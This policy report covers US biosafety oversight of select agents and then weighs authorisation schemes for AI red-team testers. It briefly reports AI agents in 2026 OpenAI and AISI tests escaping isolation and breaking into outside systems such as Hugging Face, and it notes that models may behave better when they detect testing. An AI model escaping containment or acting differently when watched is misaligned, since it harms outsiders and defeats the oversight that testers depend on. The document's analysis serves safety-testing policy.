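In June 2014, CDC announced that about 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, though nobody became ill. Scientists in its bioterrorism laboratory had tried to kill the bacteria with a chemical, wrongly assumed it had worked, and passed samples to colleagues who worked without the protection that live anthrax requires. Staff discovered the mistake only because they had left a test plate in an incubator for longer than planned and noticed bacteria growing on it.

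In July, CDC disclosed a second mistake. Its influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to agriculture department researchers, who noticed when their chickens died. The researchers told the influenza laboratory in May, but CDC's leaders did not find out for about six weeks. On 11 July, CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous biological materials, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

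Days earlier, staff had found six old vials labelled as smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storeroom near Washington. CDC tests showed that two still contained live virus. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, to hold smallpox. Someone had left the vials in a cardboard box decades earlier, long before a register existed.

Since 2003, officials have recorded at least 100 discoveries of select agents at sites that were not registered to hold them. Inspectors usually compare what a site has declared with what is in its freezers, so they cannot easily find something that nobody remembers.

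### Live anthrax from an Army laboratory

The widest failure was at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied supposedly dead anthrax for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of its samples. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years. Many handled it without precautions because they believed it was dead, but nobody was infected.

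Dugway had used radiation to kill the spores and then tested small samples for survivors, but these tests often missed live spores. Investigators later examined 33 of its stored batches and found live spores in 17.

The site was registered throughout, so its staff had FBI clearance and it was inspected. The problem was a bad procedure that everyone trusted, which neither clearance nor inspections addressed. Once a laboratory declared a sample dead, the sample no longer counted as a select agent and its recipient did not need to be registered, so a single scientific error removed all the legal controls at once.

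GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many similar mistakes had happened between 2003 and 2015. The programme had counted 10, and GAO found 11 more. In November 2016, the Department of Homeland Security learned that a private laboratory had mistakenly been sending a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011.

### Inspectors who counted vials

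In October 2017, GAO criticised the programme for inspecting its own parent agencies. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that work with select agents. They had agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's. But after the 2015 agreement, APHIS led at least three inspections of laboratories that its own department owned or ran, including one that APHIS itself owned. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the change.

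GAO also doubted that inspectors were checking the right things. Inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and checking paperwork, including whether a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Experts told GAO that this did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a drop from a vial and grow more bacteria from it without changing the count. Some thought the programme had focused too little on whether laboratory procedures worked, which may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015.

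Programme officials replied that Congress had created the system to stop terrorists, and that each laboratory was responsible for its own safety plan. They added that inspectors can easily check a lock but struggle to judge whether scientists work safely when nobody is watching.

GAO's evidence on independence is strong because it comes from the agencies' own agreements and inspection records. Its evidence on inspection priorities is weaker because it relies on a panel of 18 experts and on interviews at 18 laboratories, which have an interest in lighter inspections. The accidents still support the critics of those priorities, since an inspector could have counted every vial at Dugway correctly and missed the live anthrax.

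In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. The ministry that licensed the site also paid for much of its research. The government later moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent regulator that oversees work with all hazardous pathogens rather than only those on a short list.

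### The insider who already had access

The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from his flask but did not prove it, so some doubt remains about his guilt.

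If the department was right, registration would not have stopped him. He worked at a government laboratory, had a good professional reason to handle anthrax, and kept handling it for years after the new checks began. He had a history of serious psychological problems, but the law bars people on mental health grounds only if a court or similar body has made a formal finding or they have been committed to an institution.

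The Tier 1 suitability checks are the main response to this case. They give an employer a reason to act on worrying behaviour that would not appear in a criminal record. But they could discourage scientists from seeking treatment, and they depend on colleagues reporting one another.

### Laboratories and organisms outside the system

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory run by a company that sold medical test kits. Officials found about 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and malaria. Federal prosecutors later charged the man behind the business over the test kits and false statements, but brought no charges over the pathogens.

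CDC searched for select agents and reported finding none. A House committee complained that the agency had relied on labels and refused to test the samples, and reported that one freezer had been marked "Ebola". CDC disputed the committee's account. Even if CDC was right about the contents, the case exposes a large gap, because a private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds only unlisted pathogens does not have to register with the programme, however badly it handles them.

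Such a laboratory is also fairly easy to set up. GAO found that federal agencies had sold export-controlled laboratory equipment to apparent resellers, as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported in October 2026 in *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. A new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA covers only federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*.

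A list of named organisms causes another problem, because scientists can change an organism faster than officials can change the list. In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original Covid virus. The combined virus killed 80 per cent of infected mice, fewer than the original strain but more than Omicron alone, which killed none. The university's safety committee had approved the work. The select agent rules did not apply, because officials had listed hybrids of the Covid virus with the 2003 SARS virus, but not the Covid virus itself or hybrids of two Covid strains.

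Officials also exempt weakened strains, which is usually sensible. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after working with an exempt weakened strain of plague. He had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron, which probably allowed the bacteria to thrive. The programme can still correctly report that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003, because the strain that killed Casadaban was not legally a select agent.

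### What the rules cost researchers

The best study of the programme's harm to science is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, by Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010). They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, traced their co-authorships, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control, they examined papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

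Research on both select agents grew, with more scientists publishing more papers and more institutions working together. The work did not become concentrated in a few large laboratories, contrary to some people's fears. But each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding as before. Authors also left and were replaced more quickly, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

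The laws probably caused part of the extra cost, since guards, locks, inventories and inspections cost money. But Congress also greatly increased spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters. Some of that money paid for buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers per dollar. *Klebsiella* researchers received no such increase, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. The study also covers only two organisms, and it counts papers without measuring their value.

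Some laboratories destroyed their pathogen collections to avoid the burden of keeping them. In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection dating from the 1920s, after the anthrax letter attacks had made it expensive to guard. The university had permission, but some scientists later argued that the strains could have helped the FBI trace the letters. Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale gathered accounts of other American laboratories that had destroyed collections because of the select agent rules. Nobody knows how much was lost, because laboratories had no reason to keep public records of the samples they destroyed.

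Between 2015 and 2024, 105 sites gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. These departures may be good for safety, since they leave fewer places where something can go wrong, but they may also mean that some scientists chose easier subjects.

New applicants can wait years. Of the 15 applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019. Officials approved one of those two about five years after it arrived, and the other applicant withdrew. The programme does not say whether it or the applicants caused the delays. Some applicants may have caused their own, because a site still building its laboratory cannot pass an inspection.

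### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 FBI agents came to Lubbock. After long questioning, Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials and had misled the university. He later withdrew the statement and said that agents had pressed him into signing.

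Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. In December a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the charges about plague. It convicted him of three offences for sending a package of plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit or label, and of 44 for not properly sharing drug company payments with the university. He served a two-year sentence and lost his career.

Butler's supporters, who included leading members of the National Academies, thought prosecutors had added the financial charges because the plague case was weak. Prosecutors answered that he had broken the law and that a jury had agreed. Both accounts could be true. The case does not show that the select agent rules send honest scientists to prison, because he was charged under other laws and the new registration rules were only just taking effect.

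The programme depends on laboratories admitting their mistakes immediately, but after 2003 any scientist with a missing vial had reason to hesitate because of what might happen to them if they reported it. Recent figures are more encouraging, since laboratories reported nine losses in 2024 and the programme attributed eight of them to faulty records.

### The programme's record and its repairs

In more than 20 years, select agents in regulated laboratories have caused no known deaths, and no known illness among the public. GAO noted in 2017 that nobody had reported a theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003, and none were reported in 2024 either. This record cannot prove that registration works, because theft might have been just as rare without it, and experts doubt that the inventory checks would detect a careful thief. But the government now knows who holds the most dangerous pathogens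 and where, which it did not know when the anthrax letters arrived.

A registered laboratory also knows what it is allowed to do, because its certificate names the agents, rooms and work it covers. Most laboratories that GAO interviewed thought inspectors were knowledgeable and inspection reports were fair. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send each site its final inspection report within 30 working days.

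Officials tightened the rules after the accidents. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists an internal review and two reviews ordered by the White House. Since 2017, laboratories have had to prove that their methods for killing select agents work, which addresses what went wrong at CDC and Dugway.

GAO says the programme also acted on all 11 recommendations GAO made in 2017. CDC and APHIS now lead inspections of each other's laboratories, with checks before and after each visit. An outside review in 2019 suggested further ways to make the programme more independent. Inspectors now choose sites partly by scoring them on size, agents and past violations. But GAO closed the recommendations because the agencies had taken these steps, not because anyone had shown that accidents became rarer. Both agencies still belong to the departments whose laboratories they inspect.

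### From a list to a judgement about risk

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Agencies suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on scientists' reactions.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set permanent rules on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only might produce such an outcome, a new independent body reviews it and should reply within 90 days. A researcher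 who discovers during a project that the work may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The government describes this as a change from lists to risks. The new approach could cover an experiment like Boston University's, which the select agent list missed. The disadvantage is that scientists have to predict whether reviewers will think an experiment could do serious harm, which is harder than looking up a name on a list. Under the policy, they must ask whether experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts may disagree.

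The health department welcomed the policy, but Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought it could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

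Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so scientists could be waiting until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review body both exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced in late July that the agency was working on this.

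The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so a laboratory may need registration to hold a pathogen and a separate review before using federal money to alter it. The policy does not ban purely computational research unless the research involves a foreign organisation or country that the government considers a threat. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work.

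The new ban applies only to federal funding. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report dangerous work that someone else pays for, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A private company without federal funding does not have to report such work. Officials are considering wider controls, but they accept that stopping all such research would require a new law. Until Congress passes one, a private laboratory can make an unlisted pathogen more dangerous without federal permission, as long as its purpose is peaceful.

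## Which model fits which test: the case for authorising AI testers and the objections

The argument for a legal safe harbour for AI testers has four premises:

1. Testers can find some harmful capabilities only by running tests that risk breaking the law.
2. That risk deters them.
3. Their findings would reduce harm.
4. Lawmakers can limit the permission to honest testers.

A test needs a new safe harbour only if all four premises hold for it. They mostly hold for the image test. The case is weaker for the network and laboratory tests, because testers can already run useful versions of both lawfully.

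### When no lawful test will do

The lawful substitutes for the image test cannot show how often the complete system would produce an illegal picture or how easily an offender could retrain an open-weight model to make one.

Network testers rarely need to break the law. They do need more realistic targets, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, but they can build a harder range or find a company that will let them attack its live network. AISI's July test suggests that a convincing simulation can also reveal dangerous behaviour that seems to appear only on the open internet, since AISI reproduced the attacks afterwards by replaying the scenario.

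Laboratory testers can learn a lot from a harmless virus. If they need a listed pathogen, they can already apply for permission through the select agent programme.

### How far the law deters testers

Several AI companies have said that legal risk limits their image tests. Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that offenders are not constrained in the same way. But much of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change, and nobody has counted the tests that companies abandoned.

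Except in image testing, account bans seem to obstruct AI researchers more than criminal law does. The US Copyright Office looked for AI research that the country's anti-circumvention law had stopped and found none.

Some deterrence is also useful, because a company that fears lawsuits from third parties has a reason to make sure its agents cannot reach the internet. A safe harbour that removed this fear would make network tests cheaper for the company but increase the danger to everyone else.

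### What a test result can prove

Whether the findings reduce harm depends partly on what they can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how likely tests are to miss rare harms. If a model responds harmfully to a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests produce no harmful response is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 520 requests, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts.

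| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance that 520 requests reveal none | Requests needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If a model produces no illegal images in 520 requests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A test of this size is useful for finding common failures but not rare ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would probably pass, yet it would produce about 100 illegal images if offenders sent it a million requests.

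A tester who can reproduce a harmful output has shown that the model is capable of it, whereas no number of clean tests can show that it is incapable. But one failure is little evidence of how common such failures are. Kaur calculates that when testers want to know whether a safeguard has halved the rate of harm, a run of 520 tests with no harmful output is stronger evidence than one harmful output if the rate in question is above about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the harmful output is stronger.

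Permission to run a few hundred requests would therefore let testers find faults but not declare a model safe. To rule out rare failures with a fixed list of prompts, they would need permission for tens of thousands of requests, each of which could be an attempted crime under current US law.

Skilled testers who adapt their prompts as they go may need far fewer requests. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, its failure is as informative as about 4,400 clean requests from a fixed list when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative, and to measure them testers would have to try the campaign on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. For the image test, that means running a model known to produce CSAM, so a safe harbour that covered only the product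 under test would not cover the comparison needed to interpret the result.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent. Prompts written from the same template are not, so a long list of them may contain less information than its length suggests. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Even a reliable finding reduces harm only if someone acts on it. A company can repair a filter and test it again, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Technology Coalition adds that a rise in recorded harmful outputs may only mean that the company tested more widely or got better at detecting them, so a regulator who punished high counts would discourage thorough testing.

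A harmful answer about weapons does not by itself establish a danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because they rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. An uplift study makes that comparison, which is the main reason to run the laboratory test.

Nobody has measured how much harm dangerous capability testing prevents. Finding repairable faults before release probably helps, but the evidence does not support using a clean result to certify a model as safe.

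### Honesty is not enough

Vetting can check a tester's identity, employer and criminal record, but not her motives. If the US Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, a trusted government scientist sent them. Vetting still stops someone arrested with illegal images from using research as an excuse, because he would have needed permission first.

In July 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI and AISI acted against outsiders, even though the people running the tests were honest. Dishonesty has not been the main problem in AI testing so far, so permission to test should depend on whether testers can contain their work as well as on whether they mean well.

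### The three older models compared

The table compares the American versions of the three older systems, with British experience where it differs.

| | Exemption: security research | Licence: Schedule I drugs | Registration: select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, but the copyright exemption needs renewal every three years | Five to seven weeks on paper; about a year at British universities | Years for some new sites |
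| Who can qualify | Anyone who meets the conditions | A scientist with an approved study | A site and its vetted staff |
| What it controls | An act, such as breaking a digital lock | A named drug, its amount and its use | Listed pathogens, and the rooms and people around them |
| Whom it binds | People enforcing the same copyright rule, but not hacking law or contracts | Federal drug authorities; state law still applies | Federal authorities enforcing the select agent rules |
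| Response to a breach | The researcher loses her protection | Loss of the licence, and possible prosecution | Suspension, loss of registration, fines or prosecution |
| Main documented failure | Researchers still faced arrest or threats under other laws | One university was the only lawful grower of research cannabis for over 50 years | A registered Army site sent out live anthrax for 12 years |

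An exemption protects the widest range of people, but nobody checks their precautions. Licences and registration provide such checks, but they also cause delay and give officials discretion.

### Why model outputs are harder to control

Drugs and pathogens are physical things on an official list. An inspector can count vials, and a thief has to carry something out of the building. A tester can copy an image in seconds without changing the original, so counting a laboratory's files would not show whether anyone had copied them. Experts made a similar complaint about pathogen inventories. An AI regulator would learn more from records of who opened or copied a file.

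Officials also cannot list a model's dangerous outputs in advance, because the test is meant to discover them. They can, for example, list crimes, as Britain has done for its technology testing defence, or the computers used for the work. A list of approved models would be much less useful. If a licence took a year, as British drug licences can, the developer might have replaced the model before the tester could start.

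When the Army laboratory wrongly certified live anthrax as dead, legal controls no longer applied to it. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if a classifier cleared a batch of test images for release but missed a harmful one. A human reviewer should check a sample before anything leaves the secure system.

### The image test under each model

Under an *exemption*, Congress would exclude good-faith testing from the federal crimes of making and possessing CSAM. The tester would write a plan, run the test and delete the images without waiting for an official's approval. A critic of the developer would have the same protection as its employees. But an offender could also write a plan, and investigators would have to decide afterwards whose plan was genuine, which is unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

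A *licence* would require a tester to tell an official which models she wants to test, roughly how many requests she will send, who will see the results and when she will destroy them. The official could refuse to let her use photographs of real children. Licensing would make it much harder to falsely claim to be testing, but it would be unworkable if testers had to apply again for every new version of a model.

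*Registration* would approve a secure site and its staff to test any model. It suits open-weight models, which the tester can run inside the site. Closed commercial models are harder to test this way, because the developer's servers may generate the picture in a different building or country. The developer would have to install a copy at the site or also register its servers, and many companies would hesitate to give an outsider their most valuable software.

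The best arrangement for this test is probably a combination, in which a few registered sites send the regulator a short notice before each study. The regulator would deal with security once, at registration, and could use the notices to object to a particular experiment, such as fine-tuning a model on real abuse images.

### The network test under each model

A tester who attacks only her own range needs no exemption, licence or registration. The hard case is an agent that escapes.

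An exemption for good-faith tests would excuse the tester if a model escaped, even though the owner of the damaged computer never agreed to take part. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face. An exemption from compensation claims would shift the financial risk from the company running the test to the hospital.

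A *licence* has a related problem, because an official should not consent to a break-in on a stranger's behalf. But she could license a tester to run a dangerous experiment under certain conditions, such as having no live internet connection and keeping someone on duty who can stop the agent. The conditions would also help courts decide whether a tester had been careless. However, licensing every hacking test would overwhelm the regulator, because developers run them constantly.

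*Registration* could work for the most dangerous ranges, similar to biosafety levels for laboratories. Before using the most capable models with their safeguards off, a tester would have to show inspectors how her range keeps agents in and let them inspect it. This would fail if inspectors checked documents instead of attacking the barrier themselves. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, and an inspector who read its plans might have reached the same conclusion.

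None of the three gives a network tester much she doesn't already have, apart from clearer standards. Lawmakers could add a narrow protection from prosecution for a tester whose agent escapes, provided she followed those standards, stopped the agent and reported the escape at once. The victim should still be able to sue.

### The laboratory test under each model

A tester who uses a harmless virus is already within the criminal law. An *exemption* would help her only if it covered the AI company's terms of service, so that the company could not close her volunteers' accounts halfway through the study. She would still have to tell the company about the study beforehand, because its monitoring cannot distinguish her 77 supervised novices from people trying to make a weapon.

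A new *licence* would mostly add delay, since an ethics board and ordinary laboratory rules already cover the bench work. It could be useful for an unusually dangerous question, such as whether a model can help experts alter a virus that is not on the select agent list. Officials would have to judge the protocol, because they could not recognise the danger from the virus's name.

*Registration* already applies to a tester who wants to use a listed pathogen. She would have to find a registered site and get every participant through an FBI check. This works for a small team of trained staff but not for an uplift study, which needs people with no laboratory experience. Even if the law changed, giving them anthrax would still be dangerous, and no responsible site would do it.

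### Design choices

Legislators could give permission to a person, a site or a protocol. A tester with personal permission could work anywhere, including at home. Permission for a protocol would need a new decision whenever the tester's plans changed. For image tests, the most sensible option is to approve the site and its staff together and ask for a brief protocol.

Police should check applicants' records, but a separate body should authorise testers, because enforcement agencies are blamed for bad approvals and rarely for slow ones, as the DEA's history shows. A technical regulator would still need protection from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies.

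The statute should specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. For a site that is already registered, the statute could let a study start 30 days after notice unless the regulator objects, as American clinical trials can. Registering a new site by default would be reckless, so a new applicant should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

Rules on deletion conflict with rules on evidence, because a tester who destroys every image cannot prove what the model did, while keeping them all builds a collection of CSAM. She could keep only the prompt, the model version and the settings, from which another authorised tester might regenerate the picture. With an open-weight model, that record is nearly as dangerous as the image, so it needs the same security. She should also record the exact number of attempts and of harmful outputs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers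 and found only one result that gave both numbers. A regulator could require them as a condition of permission.

Testers need a reason to report accidents quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give AI developers 24 hours to tell the police about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Testing needs a lower reporting threshold, because a leaked image or a brief break-in may not threaten anyone's life. Prosecutors should not be able to use a promptly filed report as evidence against the person who filed it. Otherwise, laboratories will hesitate to report accidents, as scientists had reason to after Thomas Butler reported missing plague vials and federal prosecutors charged him.

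Independent testers need published criteria for authorisation, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. They also need access to a secure site. A university that cannot afford its own could book time at a public one, which would cost less than building dozens. Free access to models would also help. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

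Getting countries to recognise each other's authorisations is the hardest part to arrange. Britain could accept the inspection of an American site, but neither country can prevent prosecutions in the other unless the other changes its law. Until legislators do so, authorised sites should exchange failure rates and descriptions, not images.

### Proposals to accredit AI evaluators

Several groups want official approval for people who evaluate AI models, though their main aim is trustworthy audits rather than legal protection for risky tests.

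Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. It could inspect evaluators and revoke their accreditation. Evaluators would earn a basic qualification and then specialist ones, for example in biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited work. Several governments could appoint the nonprofit's board to make it credible abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would go further, using money from an opt-in industry fee to assign auditors to companies so that no company could choose a friendly one.

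The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organisations". Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

States have moved faster than Congress. In September, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. One covers standards for verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. In the June version described by CalMatters, the register would open by January 2029, and only registered auditors could then conduct covered audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the nonprofit Fathom as the standards bill's sponsor and technology trade associations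 as its opponents. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of licensing, due by 1 November.

| Proposal | Who would approve evaluators | Legal protection for them |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A nonprofit overseer with government backing | A conditional safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | None among its four main recommendations |
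| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes |
| California's two laws | A state agency | None in the committee's July summary of the standards bill |

None of these proposals would permit the image test. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who avoid conduct that independently breaks the law. The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe involving a model that the evaluator assessed. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the immunity probably would not cover a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. It also would not stop a criminal charge. Britain's testing power is unusual because it combines official approval of testers with a defence against criminal charges.

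Accreditors may also struggle to find a standard to apply. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing complete AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor, and that about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. This is less of a problem for a safe harbour, because its licensing body mainly has to check whether a tester can keep dangerous material secure, which is easier than checking whether the tester's measurements are right.

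### The danger of pretext and leaks

People who worry about leaks are right that even a good laboratory may lose control of a file. Leaked prompts may do more harm than leaked images. Offenders can already make CSAM with open-weight models, so a leaked test image from one of these models adds little to their abilities, though it could still hurt a recognisable child. A leaked list of prompts that get past a popular commercial model's safeguards could help thousands of people until the company fixed the model, and security rules written only for images would leave that list unprotected.

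The risk of leaks grows with the number of sites, which is a reason to register only a few and to ban taking material home. That risk doesn't justify leaving the faults for offenders to find, because offenders will not report them.

### Who gets to choose the testers

Having only a few sites also gives more reason to fear that large companies and governments will choose testers who suit them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field already concentrated in well-resourced places, with people from the Global South consistently underrepresented. Fees and security requirements would tend to make this worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

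Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier plan by Fathom that would have given AI companies some legal immunity if they proved that they followed safety standards. This could have given companies a financial reason to look for a lenient tester. A safe harbour should protect people for the act of testing but should not protect the company for releasing an unsafe model.

Published criteria and rules on appeals would limit favouritism but not end it. A government that wants to avoid embarrassment can find a security reason to refuse a critic, so testers should need permission only for work that would otherwise be a crime. Requiring a licence for ordinary red-teaming as well would give officials control over research that anyone can now do lawfully.

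### Requiring tests instead of permitting them

Some campaigners object to relying on permission because the least responsible companies will not use it. They want a duty to test, an idea that is gaining support. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The California committee notes that Anthropic urged gradual experiments with outside testing in 2024 and called for compulsory tests in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the compulsory tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research.

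Current law largely allows tests of hacking and biology, so legislators could require them now. CSAM is not on Amodei's list, and it would be unfair to require companies to run the image test before they can do so legally. Lawmakers who want to require that test should permit it first.

They would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three answers. One federal proposal would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene, Anthropic would let the government block a model, and OpenAI would give the government the weakest role. Fathom campaigns for outside verification, but its comparison reveals a gap in the case for a duty, since a compulsory test with no consequences may produce little more than paperwork.

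### Is existing law enough?

Sceptics can argue that a prosecutor is unlikely to charge a careful safety team, that companies have workable substitutes, and that a new permission might imply that all other testing is illegal. The Copyright Office had a similar worry about its own exemption.

The objections are largely valid for the network and laboratory tests. Owners can consent to attacks on their own computers, registered laboratories can already hold dangerous pathogens, and AI companies can stop banning honest researchers without a new law. A broad safe harbour would add little and could excuse carelessness.

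They are wrong about the image test, because nobody in the United States can consent to a tester making CSAM, and a company that relied on a prosecutor's goodwill would be asking its employees to risk prison. Lawmakers who doubt that a permanent permission is needed could authorise two or three sites, for a limited period, to compare the substitutes with the real test. They could then let the permission expire if the substitutes catch nearly every unsafe model.
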